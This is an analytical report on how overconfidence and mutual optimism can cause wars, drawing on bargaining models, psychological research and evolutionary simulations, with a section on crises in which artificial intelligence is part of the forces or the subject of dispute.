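# Overconfidence as a cause of war in crises involving artificial intelligence

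## Why both sides can expect to win a war

Overconfidence means believing in one's own ability, chances or judgment more than the evidence supports. Historians and political scientists have long suspected that it helps cause wars, because governments that go to war so often expect to gain from it, and at least one of them is usually wrong. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey made this idea central to *The Causes of War* (1973; fourth edition 2025). *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the new edition, quotes Blainey's claim that "most nations entered wars with an unjustified degree of optimism", with each leader expecting a victory that only one of them could have.

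This is puzzling because war is destructive. Whatever terms a war ends on, both sides would have done better to accept them at the start and keep their soldiers, money and cities. If they agreed on how the fighting would probably go, they should be able to find such terms. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave this "war puzzle" the form in which political scientists now discuss it. He asked what stops two sides from making a deal that avoids the losses of war, when both know beforehand that they will suffer some.

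### The bargaining range

Fearon illustrates the point with two people who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each person (half of $100, less the $20), so neither should accept less than that. But every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than fighting would. The settlements that both sides prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range, which exists because a fight would cost the two a total of $40 that they could otherwise share.

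Suppose instead that one player would win three times in four. That player will now hold out for at least $55, and the weaker one will settle for as little as $5. The range of deals both would accept has moved, but it is as wide as before. A difference in strength therefore does not explain a war if both sides see it.

Fearon's result requires that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute can be divided or compensated for. Fearon doubts that many disputes fail the second condition, since governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) argued that the apparent exceptions are cases in which the sides cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Most important here, the result also requires that both sides recognise a single true probability of victory, even if they cannot be sure what it is. If each player felt certain of winning,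 each would value the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

### Secrets, bluffs and promises

Fearon's explanation of how two sensible governments can hold such different expectations begins with private information, meaning facts about strength or resolve that one side knows and the other does not. Private information alone does not explain the difference, because both sides could gain by sharing it. But each side also wants a good deal, and so has a reason to lie. A weak state can gain by sounding strong, while a state with a clever plan of attack will want to hide it. Statements that carry no risk or burden then convey no information, because every government would say whatever got it the best terms. Mobilising troops or making a public pledge is more convincing, since a bluffer would hesitate to take on the risks and burdens involved, but such steps also bring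 war closer.

In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight. Their secretary of state had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Russia would have sent the same warning if it had been bluffing.

Fearon's example of disagreement about strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought their forces were almost certain to win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimates add up to well over 100 percent, a situation known as mutual optimism. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved an army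 that had seen little fighting. They could hardly share this knowledge, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

Fearon's other main mechanism doesn't require any disagreement. When power is shifting, the rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can hold it to the promise. The declining state may then prefer to fight a preventive war now, before its rival grows stronger. In Fearon's account, it fears a future attack less than the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival.

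Governments that judge their chances accurately can still go to war, so the outbreak of a war does not prove that anyone was overconfident. Jervis (1988) makes this point in *War and Misperception* with the example of Japan, which went to war in 1904 even though its navy expected to lose half its forces. Poor odds can be worth taking if the alternative is a concession that looks almost as bad as defeat.

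### Estimates that run high whatever the facts

Fearon points out that Blainey was not a rationalist, though political scientists often treat him as one, because he traced mutual optimism to "moods which cannot be grounded in fact". On Fearon's analysis, conflicting military estimates can come from private information, emotional bias, or the complexity of war, which lets competent analysts read the same facts differently. Only private information counts as a fully rational source of disagreement, because two perfectly rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability, a demanding standard that few general staffs can ever have met.

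Jervis adds that pessimism can produce optimism about war. Leaders who see no hope of an acceptable deal and expect their military position to worsen may persuade themselves that they can win now, because otherwise they would have to admit that there is no way out. Whether diplomacy will succeed is a separate question from whether the army will, but leaders who badly need one of them to succeed may fail to judge the two independently.

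*Overconfidence and War* (Johnson, 2004) gives the most general version of the psychological answer. Dominic Johnson, a scholar of international relations who also draws on evolutionary biology, argues that states are no more rational than people, and that people have exaggerated ideas of their own virtue, their control over events and their future. He traces the effect through two wars and two crises that ended peacefully. In a later commentary, RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), he maintains that states "systematically overestimate their power", and cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's finding that some false optimism came before every major war since 1740. That finding is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the cases that ended in war. As Jervis remarks, scholars study conflict far more than peaceful dealings, so nobody knows how much false optimism the peaceful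 cases contained.

Johnson also lists Russia in 1904 among the overconfident, while Fearon attributes much of the same error to Japanese secrecy, so Russia's war with Japan is a useful test of the two answers. Fearon notes that most European observers shared Russia's low opinion of Japan's chances. The main exception was Britain, Japan's new ally, which had better information. This seems to support Fearon, because people with no stake in Russian pride made the same mistake, and the outsiders who knew more did not. But a shared prejudice about an Asian army could explain the Europeans' mistake as easily as a shared lack of facts, and a careful Russian government would have wondered what Japan was hiding. Probably both causes were at work, and the historical record does not clearly show how much each contributed.

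### Two generals

The causes are easier to separate in a hypothetical case than in a real one. Two generals in different countries each tell their cabinet that their army has a 70 percent chance of winning, though anyone working from the public facts would estimate 50 percent in both cases. One general knows of a secret weapon that does raise the odds to 70 percent. The other knows only what is public and overestimates the army.

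From outside, the two estimates look identical. The difference would show only over many wars, in which the general with the weapon would win about 70 percent of the time and the general without it about 50 percent. Psychologists call the match between stated probabilities and actual results calibration. The same war can't be repeated, which is why Jervis thinks it so hard to show that a leader's judgment was mistaken. An event with a 90 percent chance of happening will still fail to happen one time in ten, so a single failure doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

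The two cases also differ in whether sharing information would help the two sides reach a deal. If the general with the weapon could demonstrate it convincingly, the enemy would revise its own estimate and a deal would be possible again. The general without a secret has nothing to demonstrate, so the extra 20 points would remain even if both sides shared all their files.

There is a difference of direction too. Secrets can be bad news, such as a shortage of shells or an ally who is about to back out, so private information should make some commanders gloomier than outsiders and others more hopeful. Overconfidence pushes mostly one way. (Even this is hard to see in a list of wars, because leaders who happen to err on the high side are more likely to choose to fight.)

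A leader can have private information and be overconfident at the same time. Fearon observes that anyone with private information should distrust an estimate based on it, because the enemy has secrets too. A general who has a secret weapon but never asks what the enemy might be hiding has a real advantage and is still overconfident.

### Three forms of overconfidence

Researchers have used the word for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated them.

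Overestimation is rating one's own performance or chance of success higher than it is. A student overestimates if they think they got five answers right on a ten-question quiz when they got three. A general staff does the same if it expects to take a capital in three days with forces that could not take it in three months.

Overplacement is overestimating how one ranks against others. Moore and Healy's example is a student who guesses that her score was the best in the class when half the class beat her. A military equivalent would be an air force that ranks its pilots above the enemy's when their records are equal.

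Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are right. When experimenters ask people for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true figure less than half the time. A planner who is 90 percent sure that a campaign will last four to six weeks is overprecise if comparable campaigns have taken anything from a month to several years. Overprecision can also accompany pessimism, since a general can be far too sure of losing.

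Moore and Healy found that these errors move in opposite directions, although many researchers have assumed that they rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know only roughly how well they did and know even less about how others did, so they guess scores closer to what they expected beforehand, especially for others. Someone who expected a score of five but got two might guess three for themselves and four for everyone else.

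Victory in war depends on how one side compares with the other, and people can underrate themselves against rivals when a task is hard. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students gave themselves on average a 6 percent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. Invading a country is also hard, so if governments reasoned like those students, both sides would be pessimistic about difficult wars and there would be fewer of them. Anyone who blames wars on overconfidence therefore has to say which form of overconfidence they mean, and why leaders facing a hard campaign would be prone to it.

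### Positive illusions

Johnson's account rests on psychological research that Taylor and Brown (1988) brought together in *Illusion and Well-Being* under the name "positive illusions". People commonly hold too favourable a view of themselves, their control over events and their future. Taylor and Brown chose the word "illusion" over "error" because they meant a lasting bias in one direction, whereas an error might be a brief mistake.

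The first of these tendencies is to overrate oneself. Most people rate themselves above average on many traits and abilities, including driving, and higher than observers rate them. People also overrate the groups they belong to, even groups that an experimenter has formed on a trivial basis. In a war, they might believe that their own soldiers are braver than the enemy's.

Gamblers under the illusion of control act as if they had more influence over dice they throw themselves. A government that expects to keep a war limited may be making the same mistake, because the enemy and third parties will also influence how the war develops. Johnson partly interprets Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine this way, since Moscow misjudged both the sanctions and the help Ukraine would receive.

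Unrealistic optimism is the expectation that one's own future will be better than other people's. People think they are more likely than their peers to earn a good salary and less likely to have a car accident. Leaders show the same bias when they know that most invasions run late and over budget but still plan on a short one.

Taylor and Brown were writing about mental health, and argued that these illusions help people to be happy and to persist at difficult things. They defended this position against critics in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994). Much of their evidence came from college students in laboratories, so applying it to a cabinet with an intelligence service is a large extrapolation. The illusions also cover only part of what Moore and Healy describe. A flattering view of oneself tends to appear as overplacement, and exaggerated control and optimism as overestimation,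 but overprecision is a different kind of mistake.

### Where artificial intelligence comes in

In this report, an AI-era crisis is a dispute between states in which artificial intelligence is part of the forces, the planning or the subject of the dispute. Two navies with AI-guided drones might face each other in a strait, or a general staff might ask an AI system to estimate its ship losses there. The dispute could also be about AI itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a contest between the United States and China to build systems far more capable than people. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how Washington could reassure rivals who might otherwise start a preventive war to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. The danger of preventive war is Fearon's problem of shifting power, and it could arise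 even if everyone's estimates were accurate.

AI might also affect the estimates themselves in three ways. First, some of its capabilities have never been tested in war. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power and each go to war thinking its chances are good. Second, the technology industry's optimistic claims about its products may influence what governments expect from them. Third, officials in a crisis may rely too heavily on an AI system's judgment. Rendall and colleagues fear this, but they grant that such a system might also reason more coolly than the people it advises.

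## How inflated estimates remove the room for a settlement

In Fearon's $100 example, the players can't reach a deal if both feel certain of winning. Leaders are seldom that certain, so it matters how overconfident the two sides can be before no settlement is acceptable to both. A short formula gives this limit, which depends on how much harm they expect from the war.

### The formula

Let the prize be worth 1. War would cost side A a share a of the prize's value and side B a share b. A puts its chance of winning at pA. B puts A's chance at pB, and therefore its own at 1 − pB.

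By fighting, A expects to gain pA and pay a, so it will accept no share smaller than pA − a. B expects to lose pB of the prize by fighting and to pay b as well, so it will concede no share larger than pB + b. A deal requires A's minimum to be no higher than B's maximum. No deal exists when

pA − pB > a + b

The left side is the difference between the two estimates of A's chances, and the right side is the total cost of the war. When the estimates agree, the bargaining range is as wide as that cost. Each point of disagreement narrows the range by one point until it disappears.

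Suppose A's true chance of winning a war is 0.5 and each side's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 of the value in dispute. Two governments that know this can settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. If each overrates its own chances by 8 points, A thinks its chance is 0.58 and holds out for at least 0.48, while B thinks A's chance is 0.42 and will concede up to 0.52. Their estimates of their own chances add up to 116 percent, but they can still settle anywhere from 0.48 to 0.52. The table repeats the calculation for other errors.

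| What the two sides believe | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Deals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge the odds correctly | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Each overrates itself by 8 points | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Each overrates itself by 12 points | 0.52 | 0.48 | None |
| Only A overrates itself, by 22 points | 0.62 | 0.60 | None |
| Each overrates itself by 8 points and thinks war half as costly as it is | 0.53 | 0.47 | None |

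No settlement is possible once the two sides' combined error exceeds 20 points, however it is divided between them. If A alone overestimates its chances by 22 points, B would have to give up 0.62 to keep the peace, which is more than the 0.60 it expects to lose by fighting. A government that judges the odds correctly can therefore end up at war because of its rival's overconfidence.

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay 2007) points out that the two sides don't both have to think they will probably win. A weak state with a true chance of 20 percent might put it at 45 percent. It still expects to lose, but its 25-point error is larger than the total cost of the war, so there is no deal left that both sides would accept.

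### Underrating the cost of war

The last row of the table adds an error about the cost of war. A side that expects war to cost less will demand more in a settlement. If both sides think war half as costly as it is, they can reach a deal only if their estimates differ by no more than 10 points, instead of 20. When each side overrates itself by 8 points, their estimates differ by 16, so a deal that was possible before the error about cost no longer is.

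Underestimating the cost of war cannot by itself remove the room for a settlement. If two sides agree on the odds and each expects even a small cost, there will always be some deal that both prefer to fighting. Fey and Ramsay (2011) make the same point in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* about models in which only the costs are uncertain. The exception would be a government that expects to benefit from the fighting itself, for instance by becoming more popular at home.

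Because a and b are shares of the prize, overconfidence is more dangerous when the expected costs of war are small relative to the prize. If each side expected a cost of 0.02 and overestimated its chance of winning by just over 2 percentage points, no deal would be possible. If each expected a cost of half the value of the prize, overconfidence about victory could not rule out a deal, because the two estimates of A's chances cannot differ by more than 100 points.

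Leaders may underrate the cost of a war because the last one cost little. *Overconfidence is the Achilles' heel of leaders* (Toft, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright dismissed worries about the oil market before the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. Wright noted that prices had barely moved during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran the previous June. Iran then effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 percent of the world's oil passes. Wright's remark concerned only one of the costs, so we cannot infer from it the total the administration had in mind, but an error of this kind makes *a* too small.

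### A rival's readiness to fight as evidence

The formula takes the two estimates as given, but a government in a crisis can see that its rival is also prepared to fight, which should make it reconsider its own estimate. When Russia ordered general mobilisation in July 1914, a step certain to bring on a European war, its French allies and its German enemies both celebrated. Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, uses this episode to ask how rational governments could be optimistic at the same time.

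Game theorists usually assume common priors, which means that two people with the same information would assign the same probabilities to everything. Any disagreement between them must therefore come from something that one has learned and the other has not. Under this assumption, a rival that wants to fight has probably learned something that makes it expect to do well, so finding out that it is ready to fight should lower one's own confidence.

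Fey and Ramsay use a dice game to show how far this reasoning goes. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They may then agree to a contest in which the higher number wins, the loser pays the winner, and both pay a small fee. If either refuses, nothing happens. A player who thought only about their own die would agree to the contest with a four, five or six.

But Alice can work out that Bob will refuse on a three or less. If he agrees to play, he has at least a four, so her four can at best tie, and a tie still costs her the fee. She should therefore play only on a five or six. Bob reasons in the same way, so a five can at best tie too. If both play only on a six, they are sure to tie and lose the fee, so neither should ever play.

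Their theorem extends this to war. With a common prior, the two sides' chances of winning, averaged over all the situations in which war would break out, add up to 1. So do their shares of a settlement. For both to prefer war, each side's average chance of winning would have to exceed its share by at least its cost of fighting, which is impossible when the two totals are equal. Two rational governments that both know war is coming therefore cannot both expect to gain from it.

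The theorem needs several assumptions besides common priors. Both sides must know that war is about to start, and war happens only if both stand firm. Either side can choose a settlement instead, on terms that do not depend on who backed down. Neither side gains from a surprise attack or a threat. Fey and Ramsay chose these assumptions to exclude every cause of war except mutual optimism, and proved that no war would occur in the model. They do not claim that all crises meet these assumptions.

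They conclude that historians should look elsewhere for the causes of wars such as that of 1914. Moltke, the German chief of staff, had argued for fighting while Germany could still come out of a war fairly well. This is an argument for preventive war, which does not depend on overconfidence. The same is true of a war to prevent a rival's expected advance in AI.

Under the theorem, war still does not occur when leaders overlook reports or ignore unwelcome ones, because such leaders know less than they could but never rule out the truth. The theorem fails for leaders whom Fey and Ramsay call "deluded", who are certain that the real situation is impossible. In Moore and Healy's terms, this certainty is extreme overprecision. A country that is sure to lose may choose war if its leader has ruled out that possibility and expects to win.

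### Offers that a rival can refuse

Slantchev and Tarar (2011) object in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that the theorem lets one side force peace on a rival that would rather fight. They give an example in which two equally strong states would each lose a quarter of the prize's value in a war, so war is worth a quarter to each. The available settlement gives one state four fifths and the other one fifth. The state with one fifth would do better by fighting, but the favoured state chooses to negotiate, which is enough to prevent war. Since both sides know everything in this example, their beliefs cannot explain the peace. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, they accepted the theorem as "mathematically correct" but thought it revealed little about crises.

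In the model they prefer, one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose B makes the offer and does not know whether A is strong, with a 75 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 25 percent chance. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. A will accept as little as 0.65 if it is strong and 0.15 if it is weak. If B offers 0.65, it ensures peace and keeps 0.35. If B offers 0.15, it keeps 0.85 if A is weak but gets a war worth only 0.15 to it if A is strong. B expects to do better with the low offer as long as it thinks the chance that A is strong is below about 71 percent.

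Slantchev and Tarar call this a trade-off between risk and return. War occurs when B is optimistic enough to make the low offer and A is strong enough to refuse it, even though both sides would have preferred any deal giving A a share between 0.65 and 0.85 to fighting.

This makes overconfidence more dangerous than the formula alone implies. Suppose the evidence supports an 80 percent chance that A is strong. If B accepts this figure, it makes the generous offer and there is peace. If B puts the figure at 70 percent, it makes the low offer and gets a war four times in five. This error raises B's estimate of its own chance of winning by only 5 points, from 35 to 40 percent, far less than the 20 points needed to eliminate every deal.

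Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of model and argued that once A refuses, B knows that A is strong and would like to raise its offer, so the war happens only because the rules of the game prevent B from making another offer. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if A could be weak, moderately strong or very strong, then after a refusal B may still be too hopeful to offer enough. They also show that if B could always reopen the talks and so prevent A from fighting, B would never have to concede anything.

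They add that a weak state has a reason to bluff, while a player with a low roll does not, because the other player might accept the bet. Readiness to fight is therefore weaker evidence of strength than readiness to bet. States take risky steps to convince rivals that they are ready to fight, and these steps are a second way optimism can lead to war.

### One optimistic side is enough

In their 2011 reply, Fey and Ramsay objected that only one side in this model has a secret, and that B's "optimism" is about whether its offer will succeed, not whether it would win a war. They also dropped the assumption that both sides must agree to fight, and found that one optimistic side is enough to create a risk of war when either side can start one. They compare mutual optimism to the presence of two students in a shared office with the light on. Either student could have switched it on, so the presence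 of both does not explain why it is on.

*Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (Fey and Ramsay 2019) illustrates this with an unproven weapon, such as poison gas or the tank in the First World War. A country may be able to attack with the weapon, only defend against it, or do neither, with equal probability. A country that can attack with it beats a country that can do neither 90 percent of the time, but loses to one that can defend 70 percent of the time. All other pairings are even. Countries with the weapon and countries with the defence both have a 57 percent chance of beating a random opponent, so if the losses from war are small enough, both would rather fight than accept half the prize.

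Yet only countries that can attack start wars. Defences help a country only against an attacker, which would start the war anyway. Two defended countries can therefore both be optimistic about winning and still stay at peace. But a country with the weapon will attack an unprepared one that expects to lose.

Much of this dispute is about what "mutual" should mean. Fey and Ramsay's first theorem makes honest disagreement between careful reasoners a fragile explanation of war, while Slantchev and Tarar show how such disagreement can still lead to war when states bluff and refuse offers. The dispute matters less for overconfidence, because neither result does much to rule out war when a leader is simply wrong. As Slantchev and Tarar remark, someone who thinks the enemy cannot see the obvious truth will learn nothing from the enemy's willingness to fight, and may even want a war to teach them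 a lesson.

### Starting from different beliefs

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) drops the assumption of common priors. The two states in its model begin with different beliefs about which of them would win if they fought to the end, and neither attributes the difference to secret information. In one example, two states watch a new weapon being used in someone else's war and interpret the same events differently because they have different ideas of how wars work.

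A small change to the dice game shows what difference this makes. Suppose Alice is certain that she wins ties, Bob is certain that he does, and each knows what the other believes. The reasoning proceeds as before until both play only on a six, then stops because each now expects to win if both have sixes. Bob's willingness to play does not worry Alice, who attributes it to his being wrong about the rules.

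Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, reply that the assumption allows for more disagreement than its critics suppose. In their example, two rational governments both know how a new weapon performed, but one puts a country's chance of winning a war at one half and the other at one third because their other information differs. They also ask where different priors could come from, since education, culture and experience are all information. They think that saying states fight because their priors differ is little better than saying they fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend their approach as a useful way to study how states with divergent beliefs settle their disagreements through war.

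Research on overconfidence partly answers Fey and Ramsay's question. If people tend to overrate themselves and their own groups, two governments with the same facts will start from different beliefs, each biased in its own favour. This claim is more specific than saying that priors differ, because it predicts the direction of the difference. But inferring the tendency from the wars it is supposed to explain would be circular.

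Fey and Ramsay prove that the two ways of describing such leaders are mathematically equivalent. A model with common priors and faulty reasoning can always be rewritten as one with perfect reasoning and different priors. Both make the same predictions, but only an account of the faulty reasoning explains where the disagreement came from.

### Learning too little

Overprecision causes harm later than overestimation does, when new evidence arrives. Suppose two governments each put their own chance of winning at 62 percent when the true chance is 50 percent, and war still costs each 0.1. With these estimates, no deal is acceptable to both. Each government bases its estimate on the equivalent of only ten past engagements. They then fight ten skirmishes and win five each.

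A government that weighs its old evidence correctly now bases its estimate on twenty engagements, and the estimate falls to 56 percent. If both sides do this, they can settle on any share for A from 0.46 to 0.54. An overprecise government treats its ten old engagements as a hundred, so the same skirmishes lower its estimate only to about 61 percent. If both sides reason this way, they still cannot settle.

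With results this even, the careful governments would need two skirmishes before a deal became possible, and the overprecise ones would need twenty. All of them began with the same estimate of their odds of victory, so an interviewer could tell them apart only by also asking how sure they were of those odds, or what would change their minds.

Overprecision can have the same effect on what a government learns from its rival's behaviour. If it trusts its own intelligence service too much, it will give too little weight to the rival's apparent confidence. Each side may do this even though it knows the other has secrets.

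### Telling bias from secrets

As with the two generals, sharing information should close a gap between estimates that is caused by secrets, but may not close one caused by bias. This is a fair test only if the two sides share nearly everything. Fey and Ramsay describe two rational governments that agree on a country's chances until both learn the same fact, after which one puts them at a third and the other at a half. A disagreement that remains after one disclosure therefore may not be due to bias. Governments will rarely share everything, but experimenters can have their subjects do so.

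Biased leaders should also err mostly in their own favour, but detecting this takes many cases. If leaders claim a 62 percent chance of winning and actually win half the time, it takes about 70 wars to distinguish the two figures at the conventional level of statistical significance.

The estimates must also date from before any fighting, and come from crises that ended peacefully as well as those that did not. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* (2017) warns that scholars often misjudge leaders' optimism when they infer it after a war. Partly for this reason, researchers have directly measured how well calibrated officials are.

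Fighting can also help show whether secrets or bias caused the disagreement, because battles reveal much of what each side was hiding. Blainey, as Toft summarises him, thought that wars end only when reality forces the two sides' beliefs to align. In Smith and Stam's model, a later dispute is less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one, as one would expect if long wars teach the two sides more about each other. The first campaigns should remove much of a disagreement caused by secrets, but if the cause is bias, and especially overprecision, we would expect correction to take longer and more people to die.

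The length of a war is by itself poor evidence of overconfidence, since governments also fight on because they do not trust the enemy to keep a bargain. Leaders' forecasts during the war are more informative. If for three years a general staff has regularly promised victory within three months, the enemy's secrets are unlikely to explain its errors, because the fighting will have exposed most of those secrets by then.

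## Where the inflated estimates come from

Besides secrets, proposed causes of inflated estimates range from human evolution to the arithmetic of choosing among war plans. These causes imply different predictions about who will be overconfident and when.

### Contests in which overconfidence pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009; final version 2011) presents a mathematical model of when natural selection would favor overconfidence, even though misjudging one's own strength seems like a handicap that selection should have removed.

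Two rivals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that rival gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the resource. Each rival claims the resource only if it thinks it is the stronger one. Each misjudges the other's strength by an amount ε, too high half the time and too low the other half. Each may also add a fixed amount k to its estimate of its own strength, where a positive k means overconfidence and a negative k means underconfidence.

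If individuals' overconfidence is exactly as large as their errors (k = ε), they never leave the resource to a weaker rival, because when they overrate a rival they overrate themselves by the same amount. When they underrate a rival, the two mistakes add up, and they will challenge anyone up to 2ε stronger than themselves. Underconfident individuals with k = −ε never challenge a stronger rival, but half the time they give way to one up to 2ε weaker.

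These two types behave differently only in close contests, where the rivals' strengths are within 2ε of each other. The model's rules give these averages for such contests.

| Individual | Rival | Gets the resource | Has to fight | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Overconfident | 1/2 of the time | 1/2 of the time | r/2 − c/2 |
| Underconfident | Overconfident | 1/4 | 1/8 | r/4 − c/8 |
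| Overconfident | Underconfident | 5/8 | 1/8 | 5r/8 − c/8 |
| Underconfident | Underconfident | 1/4 | Never | r/4 |

In an overconfident population, an overconfident individual gains r/4 more than an underconfident one and loses 3c/8 more, so overconfidence is the better strategy if r/c is above 3/2. In an underconfident population, an overconfident newcomer gains 3r/8 more than the others and loses only c/8 more, so underconfidence is stable only if r/c is below 1/3. Underconfident individuals never fight each other, but they leave half of the closely contested resources unclaimed, and an overconfident newcomer benefits from claiming them unless the losses from fighting are very high. Johnson and Fowler checked newcomers with every other level of confidence and found none that makes either condition stricter.

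At ratios between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and an unbiased population can survive if errors about rivals are small. When Johnson and Fowler let the errors vary in size along a bell curve, which is more realistic, overconfidence won above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfidence won below it. Accurate self-assessment was stable only exactly at that ratio. If fighting harms winners only a fifth as much as losers, the threshold falls to 0.45.

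Overconfident individuals can do better than accurate ones here because of the rule they follow, which is to claim a prize whenever they think they are stronger, whatever its size. A large prize is worth trying for even at poor odds, and overconfidence leads individuals to try for it when the rule would otherwise have them hold back. An individual that weighed the prize and the likely harm from a fight against accurate odds could do at least as well against the same rivals without overestimating itself. Johnson and Fowler answer that a simple rule is quicker and takes less effort to apply, which is plausible for an animal but less so for a ministry of defence.

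The rivals also cannot divide the resource, so the model does not explain why two governments that could share a prize would fight over it. It does fit the bargaining results in one respect: when the losses from war are small relative to the prize, the model favours overconfidence, and a small error is enough to rule out every settlement. In the earlier examples, each side's losses from war were a tenth of the value in dispute, which puts r/c at 10, far inside the range where the model favours overconfidence.

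In the model, overconfidence also becomes more advantageous as errors in judging rivals grow. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect overconfidence to be strongest when a technology is new or a leader is untested, as long as the prize is large enough compared with the losses from fighting over it. When the prize is too small, the same uncertainty should produce excessive caution.

### Simulated conquest

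*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) asks the same question about states, using a computer simulation that divides a grid of 900 provinces among 50 states. Every turn, each state collects resources from its provinces and compares itself with its neighbours. It attacks the one it is most likely to beat, if it puts its chance of winning above 50 percent. The winner of a war takes a province. When a state loses its capital, it breaks up, and its successors inherit its level of confidence.

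A state's level of confidence is a factor by which it multiplies its own resources when it decides whether to attack. A state with a factor of 1.5 is willing to attack a neighbour almost one and a half times as strong as itself. The factors start out scattered around a median of 1, the value for a state with no bias. States see each other's resources correctly, so bluffing doesn't work. Only real resources affect the odds in battle.

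In simulations by Johnson and colleagues, overconfident states took over, even though all the extra wars they started were against stronger opponents. The simulations covered 162 combinations of settings, with 50 runs of each. The median factor by which states overestimated their own strength ended above 1 in every combination and averaged about 1.6, though extreme overconfidence did badly.

Overconfident states gain an advantage partly because they fight more often, which Johnson and colleagues compare to buying more lottery tickets. Many perish, but a few win several wars in a row, and each win gives them more resources for the next. Overconfident states also tend to attack the same weak neighbour at the same time, which forces it to split its defences. When Johnson and colleagues required better odds before any state would attack, their advantage grew, because accurate states then passed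 up wars they would probably have won.

In this simulation, a trait succeeds if it spreads, which can happen even if most of the states that carry it are destroyed. States cannot negotiate or form defensive alliances, and in the main runs fighting does no damage beyond the province that changes hands. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that defensive alliances would reduce the advantage of overconfidence. When they made war harm both sides, the advantage shrank as the harm increased, and beyond a certain point overconfidence was no longer the most successful trait.

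### Old instincts in modern states

Overconfidence that helped people in ancestral contests over food or territory may not help a modern state, whose wars bring far greater losses relative to their gains. The modellers largely agree. Johnson and Fowler suggest that people may have kept a way of thinking that is now harmful. Johnson and colleagues explicitly do not claim that overconfidence still benefits states, citing norms against conquest, low tolerance for casualties and determined insurgents. This objection does not refute the evolutionary explanation, because a bias can outlast its usefulness. It does weaken any argument that overconfident governments must know something their critics do not.

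Johnson and colleagues note that leaders often bear little of the cost of a war but enjoy much of the gain. The ratio of gain to cost (r/c) may therefore be high for a leader even when it is low for the country.

According to Darwinian Business' review *Strategic Instincts, by Dominic Johnson*, Johnson later went further and argued in the book that moderate overconfidence can still give states an edge. His main example is George Washington, who kept fighting the world's leading military power although he lost most of his battles. One successful rebel is weak evidence, because we remember fewer of the equally confident rebels who lost. The review notes that most of the psychological research Johnson relies on studied North Americans and Western Europeans, and that overconfidence takes different forms in different cultures. If those differences are large, an evolved human tendency is not enough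 to predict how overconfident a particular government will be.

A permanent tendency toward overconfidence also cannot explain why a government's expectations change. Governments that dread a war in the spring sometimes expect to win it by summer, though human nature and the military balance have changed little.

### Before and after the decision

In 2011, Johnson and the political scientist Dominic Tierney tried to explain such changes in *The Rubicon Theory of War*. They start from the paradox that states fear each other in peacetime, yet their leaders are often too optimistic on the eve of war. The theory is named after the river that Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war.

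The idea comes from experimental psychology. Before making a decision, people tend to be in a "deliberative" mindset and weigh the options fairly evenly. Once they have decided, they move into an "implemental" mindset and concentrate on carrying out their choice. They then pay less attention to information that counts against it, and rate themselves and their chances more highly.

In a study published in 1968, Robert Knox and James Inkster asked people at a Vancouver racetrack to rate their horse's chances on a scale from one to seven. People about to place a two-dollar bet gave an average of about 3.5, while people who had just placed one gave about 4.8, even though betting had not changed the horses' chances.

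Later experiments created the two mindsets deliberately. Peter Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney (1989) had participants press or not press a button and judge how much this controlled a light, which came on regardless of what they did. When the light came on often, people who had been planning how to carry out a decision believed they had more control than people who were still weighing one. In a 1995 study by Shelley Taylor and Gollwitzer, participants who planned how to carry out a decision they had already made rated themselves more favourably, and felt less exposed to misfortune, than participants who thought about an unresolved personal decision.

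Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders undergo the same change once they see war as certain. They consider fewer bargains and approve more ambitious plans. A small rise in each side's confidence can then eliminate the range of deals both would accept, so a mediator who arrives late may find that terms both governments would have taken a week earlier are no longer enough.

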